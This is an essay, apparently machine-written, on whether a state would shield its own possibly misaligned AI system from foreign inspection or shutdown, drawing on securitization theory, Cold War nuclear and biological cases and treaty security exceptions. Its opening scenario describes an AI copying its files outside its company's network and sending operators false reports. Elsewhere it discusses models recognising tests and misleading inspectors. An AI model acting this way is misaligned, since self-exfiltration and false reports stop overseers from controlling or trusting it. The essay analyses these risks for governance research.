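# Would a State Protect Its Own Possibly Misaligned AI System on National-Security Grounds?

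## What it would mean for a state to shield an AI system

Suppose a company in one country runs a very capable AI system, and several foreign governments obtain records of the system's activity. The records show it copying its own files to computers outside the company's network and sending its operators false reports of its work. The foreign governments conclude that it is pursuing goals nobody gave it, and they ask the host government to switch it off until a joint team of experts has examined it. The host country's armed forces and intelligence agencies use the system every day, and a rival power has one that is almost as good. The company's engineers believe the records show a fault they have since repaired.

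Whether the government would agree is a question for AI governance, the study of how states and companies direct AI, and for older work on arms control, treaty law and national security. The government in the example wants the power the system brings, but it also has its own reasons to fear the system.

### The system and its host

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the computers and software that run it. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a research agenda that participants from 13 countries discussed in May of that year, distinguishes a model, which is a program that takes inputs and produces outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components to make something people can use. This distinction matters here because a model is a file that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run somewhere else.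 The computers fill large buildings and stay where they are, so a government can inspect them or switch them off.

The host state is the state on whose territory, or under whose legal authority, a developer builds and runs the system. This is usually one country, but a company under one state's law may rent data centres in another, and foreign governments then have two governments to approach.

A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and overseers did not intend and would reject. This can happen without sabotage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two ways. The first is that developers train the system towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right, without making them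 right more often. The second is that the system learns the wrong general lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and its behaviour looked correct until they moved the coin. The agent then went to the old spot and ignored the coin. A host government can therefore sincerely tell foreigners that its system works as designed, even if it is misaligned.

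Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its overseers' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Definitions vary, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes much existing work for never explaining what "control" is. The term should be kept separate from misalignment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that developers might still control an unaligned system through sufficient safety measures. In the opening case, these could include cutting the system off from the internet and watching everything it does. The host government can therefore concede that something is wrong with the system but insist that its own people have it under control, rather than deny the problem or shut the system down.

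### Five steps of shielding

A state shields a domestic AI system when it uses its power to keep foreign governments or international bodies from examining, restricting or stopping the system. Shielding comes in degrees, and the steps below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

1. Withholding information. The host does not share test results, incident reports or the location of the computers.
2. Refusing inspection. The host keeps foreign experts away from the model, its records and the buildings that house it.
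3. Refusing restrictions. The host rejects limits on the system's use, such as a ban on connecting it to the internet or on letting it help to build its successor.
4. Refusing shutdown. The host keeps the system running after other governments have asked it to stop.
5. Threatening retaliation. The host warns that it will answer sanctions, sabotage or an attack on the system with measures of its own.

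A government need not take these steps in order. It might hand over its files but refuse to stop the system, or quietly stop the system without ever letting inspectors in.

A host state may not have to decide to withhold information about an AI system, because it shields the system by letting the developer keep that information secret. AI developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, much of this stays undisclosed, partly for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property and security. Where a treaty or statute requires disclosure, the host state may be able to invoke a security exception, a clause that lets a state withhold information, access or compliance for reasons of national security.

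A state can also have a legitimate reason to refuse inspection. In arms control, verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. It involves a transparency–security trade-off, because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that make the inspected state vulnerable. An expert who sees enough of a model to judge its aims may also see enough to copy it or learn how to attack it. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists as a research direction hardware mechanisms that would let companies or states prove they are honouring commitments without exposing proprietary information. While such tools are still being researched, outsiders can infer little about an AI system from a state's refusal to let them inspect it.

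Refusing a shutdown is harder to explain in this way, because a government can switch a system off without showing anyone its inner workings. A government that refuses must have another reason, such as disbelieving the evidence or fearing what a rival will do while the system is off.

### How a system becomes a matter of security

Governments do not go to such lengths for ordinary software, but they might for a strategic asset, meaning something they treat as a source of national power that rivals must not take, weaken or overtake. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) draws this contrast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In Max's account, developers of commercial systems answer to regulators and public opinion, while those who run "state-grade" systems work in secrecy, answer to the state and tolerate more risk in critical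 applications. Max offers these as ideal types and did not measure how any government behaves. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that governments have begun to treat frontier models as strategic assets.

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), is one influential account of how a product comes to have that status. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside ordinary politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the three scholars kept the traditional idea that security concerns survival, but asked how people come to construct an issue as a matter of life and death. People can securitize economic and environmental issues as well as military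 ones.

The theory has four main parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, claims that the survival of something is in danger. The thing said to be in danger, most often the nation, is called the referent object. An audience has to accept the claim, and extraordinary measures then follow that it would not otherwise have tolerated. In the opening example, a defence minister might tell parliament that the country will be at a rival's mercy if its AI system is offline for even a month. If parliament is persuaded, the minister can classify the company's test records and turn the inspectors away. The minister does not have to be right. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of a threat was persuasive.

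The audience is the least worked-out part of the theory. Buzan and his co-authors wrote that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but they said little about who the audience is or how to tell when it has accepted something. In *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka discuss the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but still obtained Parliament's formal agreement. They conclude that scholars should look for the "enabling audience", the one that gives somebody the power to act. For a secret AI programme, that audience could be very small, perhaps a cabinet committee, and most citizens might never hear the argument. Foreign governments asking for a shutdown are also an audience, but the minister keeps the mandate even if they don't believe the argument.

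A state that securitizes an AI system claims unusual powers over it, but the theory does not explain how the state will use them. Balzacq and colleagues write that once the audience has assented, those in charge may use "whatever means they deem most appropriate". The claim that a system is vital to national survival can justify guarding it against foreigners, but it can equally justify seizing it from the company that built it or stopping the company from selling it. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two models from the American company Anthropic.

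How the speaker describes the danger may be part of the explanation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 statements about AI from American government bodies, technical organisations and news media. Some followed a logic of threat, naming an adversary and calling for urgent action, which tends to justify secrecy and wide discretion. Others followed a logic of risk, in which the harm is diffuse and the natural response is regulation and a margin of safety. The statements also differed over who was in danger. Technical organisations tended to present AI as a threat to all of humanity, which scholars call macrosecuritization. According to the essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, that framing often comes with ideas of mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty, which is roughly the opposite of shielding.

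The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that when great powers put protecting the nation ahead of protecting humanity, their fear of "the Other" outweighs their fear of the existential threat, and they fail to act together. His dissertation abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, bases this on three cases: the attempt at international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. The sample is small, and the AI case was still unfolding. The argument gives a reason to expect rival states to shield their AI systems, but it is not enough to predict what a particular cabinet will do.

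### A weapon that obeys and a system that may not

Most of the historical evidence about how states respond to unwelcome inspectors comes from nuclear and biological programmes, which are only partly comparable to AI. A state keeps a bomb because it controls it. Barring accidents, the bomb is used only when someone orders it, and the people it endangers live elsewhere. A misaligned AI system also endangers its host, quite possibly first, because it runs on the host's own networks. A well-informed host might therefore want the same shutdown that foreign governments are asking for.

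A state's reliance on an AI system increases both the system's value and its danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three features of a system's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control: how critical the connected infrastructure is, what resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A government that regards a system as a strategic asset has good reason to connect it to military planning and intelligence work. Those connections increase both the damage the system could do and what the government would lose by turning it off.

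There is some evidence that officials distinguish between an enemy's weapon and an AI system that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran in 2025. Participants, including current and former American officials, played the president's senior security advisers after a fictional cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They held that if China had launched the attack, it was an act of war, and the United States should move to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They saw the two responses as incompatible, so their choice depended almost entirely on finding out who or what was responsible. However, the exercises dealt with an attack of unknown origin, and participants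 did not face the much less comfortable request to switch off an American system for China.

### Why "possibly" matters

The host state's own safety would be a strong argument for stopping a system that everyone agreed was misaligned and slipping out of control, but people are likely to disagree about whether a system fits that description. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that bear on loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication (an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running). Three of them independently rated how well each study measured its property and how well its results would apply to real use. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored highly on real-world relevance, and the two on replication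 had conflicting results.

The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026, so the verdict is partly out of date. One of the reasons for it may hold for longer. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to obtain highly realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether a system can escape, for example, would risk an escape. In the opening example, the foreign governments could cite this review to show that the danger is credible, and the host could cite it to show that the danger is unproven.

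The host also holds most of the evidence. The foreign governments have some leaked records, while the company has the model itself, its training history and its internal test results. Outsiders cannot easily build a copy to check, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If the host demands proof before it will act but withholds the material needed to provide it, the foreign governments cannot meet that demand. Because it holds the evidence, though, the host may also see the danger before anyone abroad does and stop the system without being asked.

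Even the host state may not know whether its system is misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly detect when a prompt is a test, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it seems. Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which they may act wrongly if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait for clear evidence. The forum post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which introduces a paper on the history of the bomb, describes similar doubt about nuclear weapons. People disagreed about whether they were an existential threat when they were invented, and the post gives this as one reason why states built them and still have them.

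### One site can be enough

A single host's refusal to shut down a dangerous AI system matters more than a refusal to cooperate on many other international problems. Cuts in carbon emissions still do some good when one country refuses to make them, but countries that shut down all their own dangerous AI systems may remain exposed if another country keeps one running. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* argues for international dialogue on the grounds that a malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere. A misaligned system may harm nobody outside the building if its operators have isolated it or if it cannot spread. But if a system can copy itself across borders, the least cooperative host limits how well an agreement can protect its members.

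Outsiders would have poor options once such a system had spread. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer finds none of them reliable. The first might take about 150 detonations to cover a tenth of the world's land, and without warning and explanation, other nuclear powers would take the explosions for a first strike. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Those are the most likely to work while a system is still at a known site, and only the host state can take them without attacking another country.

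## Programmes and accidents kept from foreigners, 1946 to 1986

In five Cold War cases, states kept foreigners away from dangerous technologies, by means ranging from withholding information to openly defying a court. In three of them (the American and Soviet bomb programmes, Israel's reactor at Dimona and the French tests in the Pacific), the state controlled the danger and turned outsiders away because it wanted the weapon. In the other two, Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl, the Soviet state had already lost control and was hiding a failure. A misaligned AI system could resemble either group, depending on whether its operators can still stop it.

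### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals, with inspections to protect the states that complied. The United States was the only country with the bomb. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, offered to give the bomb up on certain conditions. In his speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. The authority would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and only it could do research on atomic explosives.

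Much of this came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a group of consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that spring. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI and other new technologies, explains that the consultants assumed inspection alone would not be enough. Inspectors who found a national uranium plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with it. If only the Authority could run such plants, any other plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

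The consultants had relied on openness and cooperation, according to an account by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch added punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for anyone who built a bomb or obstructed the Authority, and he wanted no great power to be able to protect a violator with its Security Council veto. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might make a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

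Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order of the steps. Every state would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council would oversee the agreement with the veto intact.

Whichever step came first, one side would be exposed. Baruch had promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the control system was working. One of the Authority's earliest jobs was to obtain complete information on the world's uranium and thorium, which meant surveying the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have learned what the Soviets had and then abandoned the process without losing much.

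Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that under the plan they would have to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. A 2026 forum post, *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, calls the American half of the bargain a "pinky promise". That is a little unfair, because Baruch offered to write the stages into the Authority's charter, but nobody could have forced the United States to complete them.

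Gromyko's sequence had the opposite defect. The Americans would have destroyed their bombs first, when their army had shrunk too much to defend Europe against a Soviet invasion. To find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own bomb, they would then have depended on a body that Moscow could block.

Neither side applied much pressure beyond publicity. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko would let inspectors take ordinary decisions by majority. He rejected the loss of the veto over punishment, which he said contradicted the UN Charter. In August he had argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to a press report in Papers Past's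 *Atomic Energy Control*.

Stalin's opposition was probably a bigger obstacle than the Charter. Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believe that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and he firmly opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and understood that Truman wouldn't either. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American and Soviet stocks grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

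The same dispute over the order of steps would arise in any agreement that required two rivals to open their data centres, because whoever went first would reveal how far ahead or behind it was. Zaidi and Dafoe also give reasons why AI may be harder to control than nuclear technology was. Private companies develop it, other countries have more trouble seeing what those companies are doing, and its strategic value has no obvious limit. A nuclear power, by contrast, gains little from extra bombs once it is sure it can strike back.

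Copying makes the problem worse. Baruch could count on some months of warning after a violation, because a country that seized a plant still had to make the bomb, whereas someone who copies a model already has the finished product. A government that promised to delete a model could not easily prove that no copy remained, although it could show inspectors that the largest computers were idle.

### Dimona

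Unlike Stalin, Israel's leaders let foreign inspectors in. American intelligence had discovered late in 1960 that Israel was building a large reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. Such a reactor produces plutonium in its fuel, and a chemical separation plant can extract the plutonium for bombs. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion said the reactor was for research. American scientists made two short visits, in 1961 and 1962, the second lasting only 45 minutes. In April 1963 President Kennedy asked for full access twice a year.

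The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, has released the correspondence that followed. The Americans had a technical reason for wanting two visits a year. Operators seeking weapons-grade plutonium would change the fuel about every six months, while those doing research would change it about every two years, and inspectors who came once a year could miss the difference.

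Ben-Gurion neither agreed nor refused. He wrote to Kennedy about Arab threats to Israel, raised the prospect of another Holocaust and asked for a security guarantee. He also asked the American ambassador whether Egypt would have to accept visits too.

Kennedy warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if his government could not get reliable information about the reactor. His most detailed letter arrived in June, just as Ben-Gurion resigned, and in July Kennedy sent nearly the same text to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol. Eshkol told the ambassador that the word of a sovereign state should be enough, and asked whether the United States expected to inspect India as well. Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister, held that Israel need not admit inspectors from a country that had not helped build the reactor. After about seven weeks Eshkol accepted regular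 visits in principle, but did not commit to two a year.

Kennedy's threat had partly worked, and six yearly visits followed between 1964 and 1969, though Israel kept them short. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), Eshkol tried to postpone the second visit until after the elections of November 1965. American agencies calculated that in two years without a visit the reactor could produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. Eshkol then allowed the visit in January 1965, but for one day instead of the two the Americans had requested.

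None of the visitors saw the underground separation plant, which *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes as six storeys deep. Before each visit, staff spent weeks disguising other parts of the complex so that it would pass for a research and training centre. Israel completed the plant by 1965 and was producing weapons-grade plutonium by 1966.

In April 1967 an American team visited Dimona and reported flatly that no separation plant existed or was under construction. Six weeks earlier, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau had passed on a report from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had finished such a plant there or was about to. It is still unclear whether the visiting scientists knew of that report. About a month after the visit, as war approached, Israel secretly assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

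By 1969 senior officials in Washington believed that Israel had the bomb or soon would. Burr and Cohen (2014) published documents in which Pentagon leaders argued for heavy pressure on Israel and officials debated withholding Phantom fighter jets that the United States had agreed to sell it. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote that doing nothing would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel". President Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage.

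Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969, and no record of their conversation has surfaced in either country's archives. Later papers in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) suggest that Meir promised not to test or declare a weapon and that the White House then dropped its pressure. The visits ended after the meeting. The last team, which went that summer, had complained that Israeli restrictions prevented a full examination. Some participants also thought their own government was not prepared to support a real inspection.

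Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had noted that public knowledge of an Israeli bomb was almost as dangerous as the bomb itself. The US government, which had demanded inspections, now helped keep the secret, and in 1975 the State Department still would not tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb. A country that discovered a fault in an ally's AI system might also keep it secret, particularly if it feared that publicity would spur a rival to build faster.

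Israel's diplomats also benefited from the vague wording of their promise that Israel would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin took "introduce" to mean testing a weapon or publicly acknowledging it, while the American negotiator, Paul Warnke, thought that possessing all the parts was enough. A promise not to "deploy" an AI system would be similarly ambiguous, since a developer can use a model internally without releasing it.

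Inspecting an AI system could be harder than inspecting Dimona. The American visitors to Dimona knew which signs to look for, such as radioactive waste and frequent fuel changes, and Israel had to hide an entire underground factory from them. The host of an AI inspection could show inspectors one version of a model and run another elsewhere, with little to hide except files and the use of some computers. The system might also mislead the inspectors without any instruction from the host, because models now often recognise tests. However, Dimona shows little about what determined inspectors could achieve, because the Americans came once a year, usually for a day, and had no power to insist on anything.

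### The French tests in the Pacific

France did not hide its nuclear programme. From 1966 it exploded nuclear devices in the air over French Polynesia, and the wind carried fallout to other countries. On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, to stop the tests.

The French government had prepared for such a case in 1966, when it renewed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction but excluded disputes over activities connected with national defence. According to the Court's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, France stated that the Court manifestly lacked jurisdiction, filed no pleadings and did not attend the hearings. It also maintained that the fallout was too slight to endanger anyone's health.

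On 22 June 1973 the Court issued an interim order requiring France, until judgment, to avoid tests that caused fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory. France tested anyway that summer, while New Zealand sent a frigate with a cabinet minister aboard to protest near the site. France held another series of tests in 1974. The Court could not enforce its order itself, and France could veto any action in the Security Council.

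During 1974, however, French leaders stated publicly several times that France would stop testing in the atmosphere after that year's series. In December the International Court of Justice held that these statements were legally binding. Australia and New Zealand had therefore obtained what they wanted, and the judges found nothing left to decide. They never ruled on whether the tests were lawful or whether the national-defence objection was sound.

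It is unclear how much the lawsuits influenced the French decision. By then French engineers were ready to test underground, and France did so in the Pacific until 1996. The change ended the fallout, its neighbours' main complaint, but France kept its weapons programme. It did not become more tolerant of interference either. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour before it could sail to the test site, killing a photographer on board.

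The host of a suspect AI system might try something similar, such as keeping the system running but cutting it off from the internet. Foreign governments might accept that if they could check it. Australia and New Zealand could measure radioactivity in their own air and rain, so they could check the French announcement themselves. Other countries would find it much harder to tell whether an AI system was still isolated. France could also keep its promise by giving an order, because its officers decided when each device exploded. A government that overestimated its control over an AI system could promise in good faith to isolate it and still fail.

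### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. A military compound there produced anthrax for weapons, although the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and spores escaped for several hours while the machines ran. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. Nobody knows the true figure, because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most hospital records.

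The victims had inhaled the anthrax, which could have given the compound away. Natural anthrax almost always infects the skin, so a cluster of inhalation cases suggests a weapon. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat, and repeated this when the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980. The Convention provided for no inspectors, and a state that suspected a violation could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

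In 1988 Soviet health officials presented the story to scientists in the United States, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and leading expert on biological weapons, found it plausible. The official position changed only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

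Yeltsin's admission did not show where the spores had come from. Meselson took a team to the city, where they interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the day. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound. Livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on Monday 2 April, and the team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused all the deaths. Local pathologists helped confirm the cause with tissue samples and notes they had hidden from the KGB.

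After losing control of the anthrax, the Soviet leaders moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and continued the programme. This is evidence that a serious accident would not by itself make a host state stop a dangerous AI system, at least where admitting the accident would also mean admitting that the state had broken a treaty.

The comparison has limits because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. The outbreak ended within weeks, and the Soviet authorities could lie about it without making it much worse. If an AI system were copying itself between networks, each day of secrecy could let it spread further, including inside the host country.

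An AI incident would also leave different evidence. Meselson could work from graves, preserved tissue and old weather records thirteen years after the event. An AI company's logs are easier to alter or destroy than a graveyard, and if the system did its damage inside the host's own networks, outsiders might have nothing else to examine. If copies of the system had reached computers in other countries, those countries would have their own evidence, but they might still struggle to prove where the copies came from.

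### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat about 36 hours later but told foreign governments nothing. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected a leak of their own. After ruling that out, they inferred from the wind and the mixture of radioactive substances that the source was a reactor in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident, but that evening state television announced it in a statement of a few sentences. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, later said that his government had released information as soon as it had reliable reports.

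After that, the Soviet Union was much more open than it had been about Sverdlovsk. In May it invited Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to fly over the wrecked reactor. In August Soviet scientists spent several days in Vienna explaining the accident to foreign experts. Gorbachev's policy of greater openness may account for part of the difference, but the Soviet government also had less to gain from silence. Chernobyl was a civilian power station whose existence broke no treaty, and by then countries across Europe were measuring the fallout.

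The openness was limited. In Vienna the Soviet delegation put most of the blame on the operators and said much less about a design fault: inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly raise its power. Specialists had observed this fault in 1983 at a similar reactor in Lithuania. The IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted the Soviet account and did not revise it until 1992.

An AI developer could explain a dangerous incident in much the same way, by blaming the people who set up the system and saying little about how it had trained the model. Foreign governments would then have no reason to worry about other copies of the model. The Soviet Union had more than a dozen Chernobyl-type reactors, and it restarted two of the station's three surviving reactors before the end of 1986. Ukraine shut down the station's last reactor in December 2000, more than 14 years after the accident,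 under an agreement in which Western governments had promised money for the closure. This is one of the clearest examples of a state closing a dangerous installation at the request of foreigners.

International law changed faster. Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The state responsible for an accident must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, if the accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The duty covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and several other kinds of sites and activities. The convention does not allow foreigners to inspect any of them or order a shutdown.

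The list does not include nuclear weapons. Under a separate article, states "may" report other nuclear accidents, so a government that has an accident with a warhead can decide whether to tell its neighbours. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) said that they would report such accidents voluntarily. Many other treaties have a clause that lets a state withhold information on security grounds. The Convention does not, but such a clause is hardly necessary when the most sensitive accidents fall outside the duty to report.

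Governments could copy much of this for AI and require a host state to warn others when a system escapes its operators' control. A state that concealed a nuclear accident after 1986 could expect its neighbours' instruments to detect it within days, as Sweden's had. But a model that leaves its data centre emits nothing a monitoring station could detect, so foreign governments might depend on the host's honesty until they found the system on their own computers. If negotiators also made reporting voluntary for military systems, as they did for nuclear weapons, a government could avoid the duty to report by moving its most valuable AI system into a defence programme.

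## National-security exceptions in treaties, 1968 to 2024

The 1986 notification convention simply leaves out nuclear weapons. Some other agreements apply to sensitive sites, so their drafters had to decide what a government could do if it did not want to comply. It might be able to leave the treaty, cover up part of a site before inspectors entered, or keep them out. The AI texts of 2024 return to the simpler method of excluding military systems, so they place no obligations on a government regarding a suspect military system.

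### Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, allows a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The state must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and explain the events, but nobody has to accept the explanation.

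The withdrawal clause in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took its wording from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The earlier clause also required three months' notice, but only to the other parties, and a departing state did not have to give reasons (Hansard, 1963). The NPT's negotiators required states to give reasons and to notify the Security Council as well. This gives the Council time to respond before the state is free of its obligations, although any permanent member can veto a response. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only state to have used the NPT's clause.

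Three months' notice would be less useful in an AI agreement, as would Baruch's months of warning, because the host would already have the finished system and could run it without limits as soon as the notice expired.

Five countries need no national-security exception to avoid NPT inspections, because Article III requires only "non-nuclear-weapon" states to accept them. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify promised not to hand their weapons to others and to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Countries that already had frontier systems would be exempt from inspection under an AI treaty with a similar cut-off date.

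### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

The United States later opened its civil nuclear sites to the IAEA, on terms that show what a nuclear power will accept when it can write its own exception. Those terms are in its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information and access than ordinary inspections do. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* traces these protocols to the period after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found a large weapons programme that Iraq had hidden from ordinary inspections.

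The U.S. protocol is nearly identical to the one for states without nuclear weapons, according to *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The main difference is an article exempting places tied to activities of "direct national security significance". Congress added its own exclusion in 2006. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, no current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance may be declared to the IAEA or inspected by it. Another section applies the exclusion to environmental sampling, in which inspectors test air, soil or water for traces of nuclear work.

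The United States alone decides which places qualify for the exclusion. *National security exclusion*, a Pentagon procurement rule, describes part of the procedure. When a defence contractor learns that it must report something under the protocol, it tells the Pentagon official in charge of its programme, who carries out a security assessment before anything goes to the IAEA. The agency may therefore never learn that a site existed, in which case the United States does not have to refuse inspectors access to it.

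The IAEA agreed to this exception, so a government that uses it is complying with the agreement. The agency also loses little, because the United States is already a nuclear power and is known to have secret weapons sites. In findings codified in the U.S. Code, Congress described joining as "completely voluntary" and said the purpose was to show commitment and put American civil sites under the same inspections as other countries'. The same exclusion for AI would withhold more of what outsiders need, because they want to know whether a particular system is safe, and a defence ministry might be running that system.

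### Challenge inspections and the president's power to deny one

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has far stronger inspections, and they bind every member. Under its *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections, warns the host at least 12 hours before its team arrives, and the host must let the team in. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority, and only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

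The host state can make inspectors wait, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the host up to 36 hours to bring the team from its point of entry to the site, and another 72 for negotiation if they disagree about the perimeter. Access must begin within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. In the meantime the host must record the vehicles that leave. Once inspectors reach the site they may check departing vehicles, but they may not search people leaving or their private cars. These rules suit a search for drums of nerve agent, but an engineer could carry a copy of an AI model out in a pocket, or send it over a network, long before the 108 hours were up.

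Once the team is inside, "managed access" begins. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see, and the host may take any measures necessary to protect national security. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals are present. In exchange, the host must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion by other means, and it may not use its security rights to conceal a violation.

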